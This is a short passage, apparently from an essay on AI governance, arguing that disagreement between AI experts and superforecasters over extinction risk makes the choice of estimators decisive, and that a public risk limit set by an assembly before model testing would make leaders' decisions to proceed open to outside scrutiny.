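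This works less well for AI because the experts disagree so much. If an assembly refused any extinction risk above 1%, development would go ahead under the superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) but stop under the AI experts' (3%). Whoever chose the estimators would in effect make the decision. Neither a company nor a group that campaigns against AI should have that choice.

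A public limit on risk would still be useful if the assembly set it before anyone tested the model. At present, a leader who receives a worrying estimate can decide that the risk is worth taking. If the limit were already set, a leader who wanted to proceed would have to dispute the estimate, and outside evaluators could check his reasons.
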